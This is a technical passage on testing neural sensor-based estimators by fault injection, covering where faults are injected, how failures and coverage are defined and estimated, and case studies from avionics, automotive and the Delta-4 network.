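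| Yes | Unacceptable | No | Undetected failure |

Suppose the estimated angle becomes unacceptable at 12.0 seconds and an alarm sounds at 12.4 seconds. The run is a failure if the first event decides the outcome, but it counts as detected if the controller can tolerate a wrong angle for half a second, because the alarm then came in time. Arlat and Moraes tabulated eight patterns of events, and in three of them the verdict depended on which rule they applied. The tester should therefore choose the rule in advance and record the time of every event.

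If a run is too short, it can end with an acceptable estimate and no alarm even when the fault would later cause a failure. For example, a thermometer that drifts by 0.01 degrees per second takes more than three minutes to be wrong by 2 degrees, so a one-minute run might record this fault as harmless.

### Where to inject the fault

Before a sensor reading reaches the network, software usually converts it to physical units, filters out noise, combines it with other readings and rescales it to match the training data. The combining step, called sensor fusion, often uses a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the vehicle's motion and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The same fault can have very different effects depending on where in this process the tester injects it.

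For example, a filter that averages the last ten samples turns a 20-degree spike in one raw temperature reading into a 2-degree error that lasts for ten samples. If the tester adds the spike after the filter, the network receives the full 20-degree error, which this sensor fault could not cause in service. A constant offset of 2 degrees passes through the average unchanged, so the tester can inject that fault before or after the filter with the same result.

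Preprocessing can also turn one kind of fault into another. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (De Lucas Alvarez, Laux et al., 2026) describes a spacecraft neural network that uses star trackers, which work out the craft's orientation from the stars. Software converts the orientations into a rate of rotation before they reach the network. If a star tracker freezes, the orientation it reports stops changing and the computed rate drops to zero. If a tester froze the rate instead, the network would keep receiving the last rate, which might look plausible.

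Rescaling has a similar effect on gain errors. Brandt and colleagues inject faults after rescaling each channel around its mean. Suppose the mean is 25 degrees and the true reading is 27. A sensor whose gain is 10 percent too high would report 29.7 degrees. The same 10 percent error applied after rescaling increases only the distance from the mean, which corresponds to a reading of 27.2 degrees.

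In their battery test, Skoglund and colleagues injected the stuck bits after scaling. Bits 3 to 10 of every scaled number in their data were already 1, so holding one of them at 1 changed nothing. A raw voltage of 3.7 has a 0 in all eight positions, so holding one of those bits at 1 before scaling would multiply the reading by at least 16, and by 2^512 for bit 3.

Sensor fusion can spread a fault or suppress it. A bad accelerometer reading may reach the network directly and also distort the Kalman filter's estimates of speed and orientation. A tester who corrupts only the network's acceleration input would miss the effect on those estimates. The filter may also remove most of the error from a bad satellite position before the position reaches the network.

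Testing the complete estimator is best done by injecting faults as close to the sensor as possible, as in the procedure above. This also tests any alarm that checks raw readings. Injecting at the network's inputs shows only how the network responds to a given bad input, but it is an easy way to compare networks because it needs no model of the preprocessing. Benso and Di Carlo advise injecting at the same level of abstraction as the desired results.

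### Faults that have no effect

Benso and Di Carlo give three reasons why a fault in a computer may do nothing: the program never uses the corrupted location, the program overwrites the error, or the system masks it. In their example, a campaign injects 1,000 random faults into a program with two alternative blocks of code, and the chosen inputs activate only one block. About half of the faults land in the idle block and appear harmless, although they could be destructive with other inputs.

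Skoglund and colleagues found a similar dependence on operating conditions. When they held bit 11 of the voltage input at 1, the fault had a significant effect only after the charge fell below about 44 percent. This was because the scaled voltage started between 0.5 and 1, where the number format already sets bit 11 to 1. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the bit should be 0, and holding it at 1 multiplies the value by four. A campaign that tested only nearly full batteries would have recorded this fault as harmless.

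A fault can also have little effect because the network barely uses the sensor. De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues measured how much each input contributed to their spacecraft network's output and found that the star trackers contributed almost nothing. A failed star tracker would probably leave the output nearly unchanged, but that would not show that the network can compensate for a lost sensor.

Whether to count faults with no effect depends on what the campaign measures. They belong in an estimate of how often a broken sensor leads to failure, because some broken sensors do no harm, but not in a test of whether an alarm detects bad data, because they produce none. The battery campaign covered 372 combinations of bit, input and stuck value, and the number format made at least 24 of them ineffective. Benso and Di Carlo advise testers to skip runs with a predictable result but still include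 them in the final figures.

### Brandl and colleagues' angle-of-attack estimator

*Sensitivity Analysis of a Neural Network based Avionic System* (Brandl, Battipede and colleagues, 2018) tested Smart-ADAHRS, a patented system that estimates an aircraft's angle of attack without a vane or other external angle sensor. A linear model first produces a rough angle, α_in, and a neural network then estimates the correction Δα. The final estimate is α = α_in + Δα.

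The network has nine inputs:

| Input | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α_in | First estimate of the angle of attack |
| q_c | Impact pressure, which the air exerts because the aircraft is moving |
| dq_c/dt | Rate of change of the impact pressure |
| q | Pitch rate (how fast the nose rises or falls) |
| θ | Pitch angle |
| φ | Roll angle |
| n_x | Load factor (acceleration in units of g) along the aircraft's length |
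| n_z | Load factor perpendicular to the wings |
| V_D | Downward velocity |

The networks that the team had studied for this task were small, with one or two hidden layers and 10 to 30 neurons.

The team simulated all the faults but based the sensor noise on measurements. They recorded a sensor unit at rest for two hours, at 20 samples per second, and fitted a model in which each noise value depends on the previous ten. Unlike independent Gaussian noise, this model keeps the correlation between neighbouring samples. They built a second noise model from recordings aboard an aircraft, where the white-noise component was about 40 decibels stronger, or roughly 100 times larger in amplitude. The team calls this flight noise, although they selected mainly periods when the aircraft was taxiing or waiting for clearance.

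The simulator injected some faults well upstream of the network. To imitate poor satellite reception, it removed satellites from a simulated sky and let the receiver calculate a less accurate position. To imitate a dead accelerometer, it set the sensor's output to zero. Brandl and colleagues used the following schedule:

| Fault | Time |
|---|---|
| Receiver loses all satellites | 16 to 46 s |
| Accelerometers begin to heat up | From 50 s |
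| Receiver loses some satellites | 60 to 90 s |
| Receiver's Kalman filter stops updating | 100 to 130 s |
| Accelerometers read zero | From 150 s |

Of the 36 main simulations, 18 used the sensor's background noise and 18 used flight noise. The nine flight scenarios lasted between 1,070 and 2,200 seconds and included stalls, glides and sudden movements of the elevator, ailerons and rudder.

None of the satellite-navigation faults visibly worsened the estimated angle. A second Kalman filter, which combined the satellite and inertial data, continued with the inertial measurements alone, and this was enough for the network. In a comparison of two types of receiver filter, stopping the updates did cause position errors of almost 200 metres, but position is not one of the network's nine inputs. The velocity errors were only 2 to 9 metres per second.

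The zero reading from the accelerometers was the only fault in the schedule that clearly affected the output. The error reached 5.4 degrees with background noise and 4.5 degrees with flight noise, which Brandl and colleagues considered unacceptable. In level flight n_z is about 1, so a reading of zero corresponds to free fall. During the stall manoeuvre, the network's corrected angle was still closer to the truth than the linear model's first estimate. The smaller error under the stronger flight noise is not good evidence that noise helps, because the accelerometers always failed at the same moment.

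Heating the accelerometers made no visible difference in the main simulations. Brandl and colleagues then ran a separate 100-second simulation in which the temperature rose by 2 kelvin per second and the accelerometers were 100 times more sensitive to temperature than before, at 2 percent per kelvin. The error grew to 5 degrees by the end, when the sensors were 200 kelvin hotter. The researchers call this sensitivity very high for a commercial sensor. However, their table of sensor settings lists a maximum of 1 percent per kelvin for the accelerometers, so it is hard to tell how large the safety margin is.

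The design worked well as a search for weaknesses. It covered varied manoeuvres and two noise levels, and it identified the accelerometers as the sensors to protect. It cannot provide a failure probability, because the accelerometers always failed 150 seconds into the flight and each satellite fault lasted 30 seconds. A longer outage could do more harm, since inertial navigation errors build up over time. Benso and Di Carlo write more generally that hand-picked cases are needed to reveal design flaws, while random selection is needed to rate how a system behaves under faults.

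The overlap between faults also limits what the results can show, because one fault can hide another. Once the accelerometers read zero, for instance, their temperature no longer matters. Arlat and Moraes note that a series of faults in one run reveals only their combined effect. The satellite faults were also only 10 to 14 seconds apart, so errors left in the filters by one could have carried over into the next. Brandl and colleagues call the overlap a conservative choice, since two faults at once should be harder to handle than one. That is reasonable for the faults the estimator withstood, such as losing satellites while the accelerometers were heating up.

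To estimate a probability, the team would have needed separate runs, each with one randomly timed fault chosen according to how often it occurs. Faults that share a cause, such as a power cut, would count as one event.

### Campaigns on other regression networks

The 2026 benchmark by Brandt and colleagues is far larger. They tested every fault type on every channel at 20 severities, rather than sampling. For the battery dataset, this meant 1,400 combinations, each applied to 158,126 test windows, for a total of more than 220 million estimates per model.

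Every model's average error at least doubled on the battery data. ModernTCN, a convolutional network, was the most accurate model on clean data in six of the nine datasets but had the largest relative increase in error overall. The table compares its root-mean-square error with that of XGBoost, the decision-tree model.

| Estimated quantity | ModernTCN, clean | ModernTCN, faulty | XGBoost, clean | XGBoost, faulty |
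|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | 0.009 | 0.08 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 2.4 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 12.4 |
| Tyre temperature (degrees) | 2.4 | 11.4 | 3.7 | 4.4 |

The faults reversed the ranking for battery charge and tyre temperature. For heart rate, ModernTCN's error more than doubled but was still less than half of XGBoost's, so an engineer who looked only at the relative increase would have chosen the worse estimator. The tyre result is less certain because it comes from only 280 test windows.

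Averages can also hide a model's weakest point. Brandt and colleagues recorded the lowest severity at which any single fault made a model no better than always guessing the average value. On the battery data, XGBoost reached this threshold at 10 percent severity and ModernTCN at 45 percent, even though XGBoost had the lower average error under faults. However, a low-severity fault can still do serious damage. For a stuck channel, severity only sets the value at which the channel sticks, and the true signal is lost at every severity.

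On data from a simulated chemical plant with 33 channels, six of the nine models stayed within 1 percent of their clean error. This is weak evidence of robustness because the estimates were not very good to begin with. XGBoost's clean error was about 76 percent of the error from guessing the average, so it had little accuracy to lose.

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* covers forecasting networks, which perform a related regression task. It draws a random severity for each test window and corrupts up to half of the eligible channels in most scenarios. It then compares the error on the same windows with and without the fault. On road-traffic data, the network with the lowest clean error had the second-largest relative increase under its worst fault. The severities come from a uniform distribution chosen to make datasets comparable, not from field data, so the paper warns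 that its scores do not estimate how often faults occur and cannot certify safety.

In their spacecraft study, De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues examined a different readout, the network's uncertainty. Their network corrects a gyroscope's measurements and, on clean simulated data, reduced the mean error from 0.0066 to 0.0006 degrees per second. They then added correlated noise, vibration, offsets and drift, and froze the star trackers for 2, 5 or 15 seconds, depending on the intensity level.

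Five copies of the network, trained from different starting points, disagreed more as the faults became more intense, and their levels of disagreement on clean and faulty data overlapped little. Each copy's estimate of the noise in its inputs also rose, but with more overlap between clean and faulty data. Disagreement between copies could therefore serve as an alarm for faulty inputs.

The study did not measure how accurate the corrections remained under faults. It also reports results by intensity, not by type of fault, so it is unclear whether a frozen star tracker alone would cause enough disagreement to set off the alarm. The paper is also inconsistent about training, since it describes the faulty data as absent from training but mentions retraining the five copies with the faults included. If the copies had already trained on such faults, the alarm might work less well, or at least differently,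 with faults they had not seen.

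## When an estimation error counts as a failure

A computer crash is an obvious failure, but a neural estimator with a dead sensor still returns a number. The tester therefore has to use some judgement to set a failure criterion.

Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable". An output can meet its written specification and still be unacceptable to the user, in which case the specification is at fault.

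### Size, duration and consequence

Suppose an angle-of-attack estimator runs for 60 seconds with a faulty sensor. The error is 0.3 degrees except during a 1.5-second burst, when it is 6 degrees. The mean error is (58.5 × 0.3 + 1.5 × 6) / 60 = 0.44 degrees, so the run passes if the criterion is a mean error below 1 degree but fails if it is a peak error below 5 degrees. The table compares this trace with two others.

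| Error over 60 seconds | Mean below 1 degree? | Peak below 5 degrees? | Never above 2 degrees for more than 1 second? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 degrees, with one burst of 6 degrees for 1.5 seconds | Pass (0.44) | Fail | Fail |
| 0.3 degrees, with ten separate bursts of 6 degrees for 0.1 seconds | Pass (0.40) | Fail | Pass |
| 1.5 degrees throughout | Fail (1.5) | Pass | Pass |

A mean also depends on how long the run lasts. With the same 1.5-second burst, the mean error would be 1.7 degrees over 6 seconds and 0.31 degrees over ten minutes. A duration rule avoids this problem, but it misses an error that dips below 2 degrees every 0.9 seconds. Limiting the total time above 2 degrees within any ten seconds would catch that error.

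The error limits should come from the system that uses the estimate. If a flight controller keeps the wing 4 degrees below its stalling angle, an estimate that is 5 degrees too low could let the aircraft stall. An estimate that is 5 degrees too high could make the controller push the nose down unnecessarily, which is a nuisance at cruising altitude and dangerous just after take-off. A criterion based on absolute error treats these cases alike.

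Avižienis and colleagues grade failures by their consequences and set a maximum acceptable probability for each grade. The harm from a minor failure is about as large as the benefit of correct service, while the harm from a catastrophic failure is orders of magnitude larger than that benefit. An estimator may therefore need several failure criteria, with lower acceptable probabilities for more harmful errors.

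### Failures with and without a warning

A wrong estimate does less harm if it comes with a warning and the vehicle has a fallback. Avižienis and colleagues call a wrong output a signalled failure if it comes with a warning and an unsignalled failure if it doesn't. In their taxonomy, a silent failure is one where the system delivers no output, although engineers often use the term for unsignalled failures.

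In satellite navigation, whether an error counts as a failure depends on its size, how long it lasts and whether the system gives a warning. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011) defines the alert limit as the largest error the system may have without issuing an alert, and the time to alert as the longest it may take to issue one. A receiver in flight cannot measure its true error, so it calculates a protection level, a bound that the error should exceed only with a very small, agreed probability. If the protection level is above the alert limit, the system counts as unavailable. An integrity failure occurs when the error stays above the protection level for longer than the time to alert and the system issues no alert.

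The same scheme would suit a neural estimator that returned an error bound with each estimate. With an alert limit of 2 degrees, the possible results are:

| True error | Stated bound | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 degrees | 1.2 degrees | Acceptable output |
| 3.0 degrees | 3.5 degrees | Wrong output with a warning |
| 0.5 degrees | 3.5 degrees | Unnecessary warning |
| 1.6 degrees | 1.2 degrees | Misleading, but within the alert limit |
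| 3.0 degrees | 1.2 degrees | Hazardously misleading: wrong output without a warning |

The results should also report unnecessary warnings, because an estimator that always gave a warning would have no unsignalled failures but would be useless. Many neural estimators return no error bound, so the tester needs another source of warnings, such as disagreement between several copies of the network.

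According to Navipedia, civil aviation usually states accuracy as the error that 95 percent of readings stay below, while integrity requirements concern 99.999 to 99.9999999 percent of readings. An estimator could therefore meet a 95 percent accuracy requirement and still be wrong by any amount for three minutes of every hour.

A run may produce no misleading output only because healthy sensors happened to compensate for a bad one. *The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram* (Tossaint, Samson and colleagues, 2006) addresses this by recalculating the position for every subset of four or more visible satellites. On one day in the Canary Islands, a European test system produced no misleading positions when it used all the visible satellites, but a huge number when it used subsets. A tester could similarly repeat each fault in a neural estimator's inputs with other sensors missing, provided the network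 can run without them.

### The true value and the reference run

An estimate under fault can be far from the true value, far from the estimate in the reference run, or both. If the reference run has a signed error e and the fault shifts the estimate by s, the error under fault is e + s, so e and s can cancel. In the following cases, the true angle is 10 degrees and the limit is 2 degrees.

| Reference estimate | Estimate under fault | Deviation from reference | Deviation from truth |
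|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 10.1 | 2.4 (fail) | 0.1 (pass) |
| 11.8 | 12.3 | 0.5 (pass) | 2.3 (fail) |

In the first case, the fault happens to correct an estimate that was already wrong. In the second, a small shift pushes a mediocre estimate over the error limit. Whether the user received a bad angle depends only on how far the estimate is from the true value, so a run should count as a failure when that error exceeds the limit.

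### When a controller acts on the estimate

When a controller steers a vehicle by the estimate, the resulting feedback can make an estimation error harmless or much worse.

Take a controller that tries to keep a car in the middle of its lane. At each step it corrects a fraction k of the estimated sideways position. If x is the true position and e is the estimation error, then

x(t + 1) = x(t) − k·(x(t) + e(t)).

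With a constant error e, the car settles at x = −e. If the estimate is off by 20 centimetres, the car drives 20 centimetres from the centre while the estimate is zero. Changing k does not remove this offset, because the controller uses only the estimate.

If random errors are independent from one step to the next, the standard deviation of the car's position is √(k / (2 − k)) times that of the errors. For k = 0.1 this factor is 0.23, so gentle steering removes most of the noise. For k = 1.8 it is 3, because the controller overcorrects at each step.

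Late estimates can be worse than noisy ones. If every estimate is exact but two steps old, the car is stable only when k is below about 0.62. With k = 0.8, a car that starts 1 metre off centre swings to 1.6 metres off centre on the other side, then to 2.2 metres on the original side, and the swings keep growing.

The network's accuracy alone may therefore be a poor guide to harm. Khound, Mohammed and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Performance Index Modeling from Fault Injection Analysis for an Autonomous Lane-Keeping System*, using a small robot car whose network turns camera images into steering commands. They applied five image faults at three strengths to recorded images and measured how far each fault moved the steering commands from the clean ones. Then they let the robot drive with the faulty images for about six seconds and measured how far its path departed from the clean run.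 They expressed each score as a fraction of the worst result in its test.

Slight colour fringes scored 0.99 in the replay, almost the worst result, but 0.17 on the track, the best of the 15 faults. Across all 15, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.16. Some of this disagreement is probably measurement error, since each driving score came from a single run and the robot's position came from motion sensors that drift. Both scores also use the fault-free run as the standard, so neither measures how well the robot stayed in its lane.

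*Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation* (2025) reports uneven results from 50 simulated drives with Autoware, an open-source driving system. In each drive, one sensor signal either stopped or became very noisy when the car reached a chosen point on the route. The criterion for failure was how the car behaved. It could finish the route, run out of time (usually because it had stopped safely), leave its lane or collide.

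Faults in the satellite receiver and accelerometer did no harm. When the gyroscope signal stopped, the car also finished every drive, because a Kalman filter skipped the missing readings and relied on matching LiDAR scans to a map. But the filter did use noisy gyroscope readings, which made the car swerve, sometimes into pedestrians or obstacles. Heavy LiDAR noise, by contrast, made the car stop, while with no LiDAR data it kept driving until it hit something. These results apply to one route and one configuration, without a working camera.

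Scores for object detection have the same weakness as average estimation errors. *EPSM* (2025) points out that a perception system with high precision and recall can still make a mistake that causes a severe accident. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes weighting each error by the effort a vehicle would need to avoid the resulting collision. Testers can calculate this effort without a complete control system, but the calculation leaves out any later correction by the controller.

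### False perceptions at an intersection

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues bypassed the sensors and the network and injected errors, which they call hallucinations, between perception and control. A simulated car had to cross a one-way street while five other cars with the right of way approached. The team altered the positions of the other cars before passing them to the simulated car's controller, which predicted the gaps between those cars and aimed for the nearest gap it could reach.

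Of the 18,356 simulations, 8,695 were reference runs and 9,661 had injection switched on. Both groups had ordinary sensor error. The table gives the odds of a collision relative to the reference runs, with 95 percent confidence intervals, and the average reduction in the smallest distance to another car.

| Injected error | What the controller received | Odds ratio for collision | Reduction in distance |
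|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One car missing | 5.20 (3.91–6.88) | 1.42 m |
| Blind region | No cars within a strip 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.92 (3.69–6.54) | 1.85 m |
| Angular drift | All positions rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 (1.94–3.27) | 1.72 m |
| Phantom perception | A car that did not exist | 2.23 (1.53–3.17) | 1.60 m |
| Latency | Positions about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds old | 1.81 (1.11–2.81) | 1.11 m |
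| Linear drift | All distances to the intersection multiplied by one random factor from 0 to 2 | 1.46 (0.68–2.74) | 1.52 m |

Taken together, the injected errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09, from roughly 1 collision per 100 runs to about 4. The average smallest distance fell from 8.62 to 7.02 metres.

Linear drift was the only type that did not significantly increase the odds of a collision, although it reduced the distance by more than missed detections did. A tester who counted only collisions would have passed it, even though it might have failed a test that required a safety margin. The collision result does not show that linear drift is harmless, because it is based on only about 500 runs, compared with about 4,000 for angular drift, and its confidence interval ranges from a modest decrease in the odds to a near tripling.

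However, much of the reduction in distance, including the reduction under linear drift, probably comes from some difference between the injection runs and the reference runs other than the injected errors. In half of the injection conditions, the software set at the start of each run whether the error would occur at all, with a probability of 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 percent. About 82 percent of these runs should have contained no injected error, yet the average distance across all of them was 1.73 metres shorter than in the reference runs. If the error-free runs had matched the reference runs, the runs with errors would have had to be about 9.5 metres shorter on average, which is more than the original 8.62 metres.

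The collision results are more plausible because the odds of a collision rise with the probability of an error. The odds did not change significantly at error probabilities of 1 or 5 percent, but at 50 percent they were 8.53 times those in the reference runs. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many injected errors became active.

The direction of an error mattered as much as its size. Rotating the perceived positions by 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, while the same rotation to the left had no significant effect. When the missing or phantom car was third in the line of traffic, the odds fell to 0.24 times the reference value. These results depend on one intersection's layout and a deliberately simple controller, but they show that a false perception can make a collision less likely, just as a fault can move an estimate closer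 to the true value.

### Tests on real hardware

A simulation on an ordinary workstation may hide delays that would occur in the vehicle. Hardware-in-the-loop testing can expose them because it runs the driving software on the kind of embedded computer a vehicle would carry, while another machine simulates the road. Avižienis and colleagues would class a late estimate as a timing failure, even if its value is correct.

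*FaultGene* is a language model that writes fault scenarios for such a test rig. Yuan and Kurdahi trained it on 600 combinations of driving scenario and fault, then tested it on 200 others. For a driving system with separate perception, planning and control, about 89 percent of FaultGene's scenarios compiled and ran, compared with 55 percent of those written in one attempt by a language model without this training.

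The effect of a fault depended heavily on the manoeuvre. In tests that engineers prepared by hand, with 10 percent of camera frames missing, the system completed 94 percent of its runs when following another car but only 55 percent when overtaking. In FaultGene's scenarios, the completion rates were 92 and 62 percent. These scenarios revealed the same weakness but made overtaking look safer than it was, so they are better for finding dangerous situations than for measuring how dangerous those situations are.

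Yuan and Kurdahi also flipped bits in the computer's registers. Errors in the control software did the most damage and errors in the perception software did the least, perhaps because later stages could correct the perception errors. This ranking is for computing faults and may not hold for broken sensors.

FaultGene is estimated to cut the preparation time for each type of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes. For a campaign of 1,000 runs with 20 fault types, the total falls only from 440 to 203 hours, because the runs take as long as before.

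### Injecting at the sensor or at the output

Injecting errors at the perception output makes a test more general. The controller receives the same input whether a car is missed because of a dirty lens, a poorly trained network or an attack. One campaign can therefore cover many causes, including some that nobody has identified yet, and engineers can reuse it after replacing a sensor. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reproduces the perception errors that attacks would cause without reproducing the attacks.

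Output errors are also easier to analyse mathematically than the inside of a network. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models missed detections as random switching between states and measurement noise as a continuous random process. It uses this model to prove that a class of driving systems remains stable despite such errors, and applies the result to adaptive cruise control.

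Injecting errors into the perception output does not show which sensor fault would cause them, how often they would happen, or whether they could happen at all. In the Autoware tests, heavy LiDAR noise led to a safe stop, while a complete loss of LiDAR data led to collisions. A tester who only deleted cars from the perception output would not have learned that the two faults have different effects.

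For a neural estimator, the two approaches can answer different halves of the same question. Adding errors to the estimated angle shows which errors the flight controller can tolerate, and so where to set the failure criterion. Corrupting the sensor readings then shows which faults push the estimate past it. In terms of probabilities,

P(failure | sensor fault) = Σ P(error pattern | sensor fault) × P(failure | error pattern),

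where the sum covers all the error patterns the fault can produce, and each pattern includes the error's size, its course over time and any warning.

This works only if the injected errors resemble those the estimator really makes, which is hard to guarantee because of feedback. The error from a stuck sensor depends on how the aircraft moves, which depends on how the controller responds to the wrong estimate. Some runs therefore need to inject the fault at the sensor and let the controller act on the resulting estimate.

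## Coverage and how it is estimated

After a campaign, the failure criterion divides the runs into passes and failures, and the simplest summary is the percentage that passed. Engineers call this coverage, but they also use the word for several other measures. A claim of 99 percent coverage could mean that an estimator withstands almost every sensor fault, or only that the testers tried almost every fault on their list.

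### Four meanings of coverage

According to Avižienis and colleagues, coverage in the broadest sense measures how well the situations in a test represent those the system will face in service. Narrower meanings express coverage as a percentage but differ in what it is a percentage of.

| Meaning | What 99 percent would mean for an angle-of-attack estimator |
|---|---|
| Probability of handling a fault | When a sensor fault occurs, the estimator avoids failure with probability 0.99 |
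| Share of the fault list tested | The campaign injected 99 percent of the listed faults |
| Assumption coverage | 99 percent of the sensor faults in service match the fault model |
| Share of code or neurons exercised | The tests ran 99 percent of the program's statements, or activated 99 percent of the network's neurons |

The probability of handling a fault is the usual meaning in fault injection, and it applies directly to a neural estimator.

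The share of listed faults that have been tested measures only the testers' progress. An estimator could fail every run of a 1,400-fault list, and coverage of the list would still be 100 percent. The figure is still worth reporting because it shows how much of the list remains untested.

Assumption coverage matters as much for a neural estimator as for any other system. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, relates it to dependability as follows:

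P(system works) = P(system works | assumptions hold) × P(assumptions hold) + ε,

where ε is the chance that the system works even though an assumption is false. Suppose an estimator withstands 99 percent of the faults in its fault model, but only 95 percent of real sensor faults match the model. It then withstands at least 0.99 × 0.95, or 94 percent, of real faults. Nobody has tested the other 5 percent, so the true figure could be anywhere from 94 to 99 percent.

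Avižienis and colleagues distinguish two ways fault assumptions can be wrong. A component may fail unexpectedly, like the worn humidity sensors whose errors matched no single formula. Or components that engineers assumed would fail independently may fail together, as when several sensors lose a shared power supply.

A broader fault model has higher assumption coverage but is harder to satisfy. In Powell's example, a group of computers must keep working when one breaks. Two computers are enough if a broken one always stops, but the group needs four if a broken one can send arbitrary messages. Similarly, a fault model that let a broken sensor deliver any reading would include every real fault on that channel, but an estimator that depends on the sensor would be unlikely to pass.

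The share of code exercised is a very poor measure of how thoroughly a neural estimator has been tested. An ordinary program takes different branches for different inputs, but a typical network performs the same multiplications and additions every time, so a single healthy reading can run all of its code.

Researchers have therefore proposed counting neurons instead. The original measure, from 2017, is the proportion of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. Later versions divide each neuron's output range into sections, or look for outputs outside the expected range. *Neural Coverage*, a measure from 2023, uses the variance of the outputs and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that adding tests can lower this measure. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from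 a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger set still includes the first two tests. The measure's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, order alone could lower the result by up to 10.42 percent.

Even a well-behaved neuron measure would not show whether the estimates were right. A dead sensor may push many neurons to unusual values, which raises neuron coverage whether the estimated angle is off by 0.1 degrees or 10. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) cites preliminary experiments that found no significant correlation between such measures and a network's performance or robustness to adversarial attacks. It adds that a test set with high neuron coverage may simply share the biases of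 the training set. Neuron coverage may help testers look for inputs unlike those already tried, but it cannot replace a count of failures.

### Coverage as a conditional probability

Let f be a fault and a an operating condition, including the manoeuvre, the weather and the sensor noise. Let s(f, a) be 1 if the estimator avoids failure in that combination and 0 if it fails. Coverage is then

c = Σ P(f, a | a fault has occurred) · s(f, a),

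where the sum covers all combinations of fault and operating condition. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, point out that each individual combination either passes or fails. A value such as 0.96 arises only from averaging over combinations, so it depends on how likely each one is. Coverage is therefore not a property of the network alone.

The simplest way to estimate c is to draw n combinations at random, with the probabilities they have in service, and run each one. If k runs fail, the estimate is

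ĉ = 1 − k/n.

For example, 40 failures in 1,000 runs give an estimated coverage of 96 percent. Another 1,000 runs would probably give a slightly different figure, so the estimate needs a confidence interval. A common one, the Wilson score interval, runs between the two values of

(ĉ + z²/2n ± z · √(ĉ(1 − ĉ)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. In the example it extends from 94.6 to 97.0 percent.

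Textbooks often give the shorter formula ĉ ± z · √(ĉ(1 − ĉ)/n), which relies on a normal approximation and works badly when coverage is close to 100 percent. With one failure in 100 runs, its upper limit is about 101 percent. With no failures, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that coverage is known to be exactly 100 percent.

Both formulas assume that the runs are independent, but overlapping or neighbouring windows from one recording aren't, because they share the same manoeuvre and weather. Treating each of the millions of estimates in the benchmark by Brandt and colleagues as a separate experiment would give an interval that is far too narrow. Counting each recording or simulated flight as one experiment is safer.

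The length of the runs can also bias the coverage estimate. Arlat and colleagues define coverage as a function of time, C(t), the probability that the system has responded correctly by time t after the fault. For an alarm, stopping the runs early makes coverage look too low, because some alarms would have sounded later. For a bare estimator, it makes coverage look too high, because a slow drift may not have caused a failure yet.

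Very high coverage takes many runs to measure. If one fault in 100,000 leads to failure, a random campaign needs 100,000 runs to expect one failure. *A variance-reduction technique via fault-expansion for fault-coverage estimation* (Smith, Johnson and colleagues, 1997) describes estimating coverage for ultra-dependable systems as "a daunting task".

### The Delta-4 campaign

Arlat and colleagues estimated coverage for the Delta-4 computer network using a test network of four nodes. Each node consisted of a computer and a controller card that connected it to the other nodes. The card was supposed to disconnect its node if it detected an error in itself.

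The team used the Messaline tool to inject hardware faults into one node's card, forcing the voltage on up to three chip pins at a time to a logical 0 or 1. They did this on 86 chips. Most faults were intermittent, because the team considered these the most likely in service, but some were transient or permanent. A fault counted as tolerated if the communication protocol kept working correctly on the other three nodes. The team ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, or roughly ten weeks in total.

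| Controller card | Protocol software | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Limited self-checking | Version 2 | 85.02% |
| Limited self-checking | Version 2.3 | 90.32% |
| Enhanced self-checking | Version 2.5 | 99.55% |

The 99.55 percent comes from 4,019 significant experiments, and the system did not tolerate the fault in 18 of them. An experiment was significant if the forced voltage caused an error, which the team checked with current sensors on the injection devices. In a typical series, 93 percent of the experiments were significant. At that rate, counting the inactive faults as tolerated would have raised the result only to 99.58 percent, but the difference would be larger in a campaign where most faults were inactive.

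Arlat and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 99.34 to 99.70 percent. These limits match the Wilson formula with z = 1.645, which gives 95 percent confidence in each limit separately. For 95 percent confidence that both limits hold, the usual value is z = 1.96, which gives a slightly wider interval of 99.29 to 99.72 percent.

The 18 failures differed in severity. Going by the published percentages, 13 faults disconnected one healthy node along with the faulty one, and five disconnected all three healthy nodes. A single coverage figure does not show this difference, just as it would not show whether an angle was wrong by 3 degrees or by 30.

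The campaign also helped the team find and fix defects in the protocol software. However, partial tests of version 2.5 on the old card gave about the same results as version 2.3, so most of the final improvement came from the new card.

The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of experiments, not for the possibility that real faults differ from voltages forced onto pins or occur in different proportions. Because all the faults were in hardware, the 99.55 percent figure does not indicate how well a neural estimator would work with a broken sensor.

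### When nothing detects the fault

Delta-4 had circuits and software designed to detect and contain faults, but many neural estimators have neither. Their networks apply the same function to faulty and healthy readings, and coverage measures how often the estimate happens to stay acceptable despite a fault. This may be because other sensors compensate for the fault, the network averages it away, or the network hardly uses the faulty sensor.

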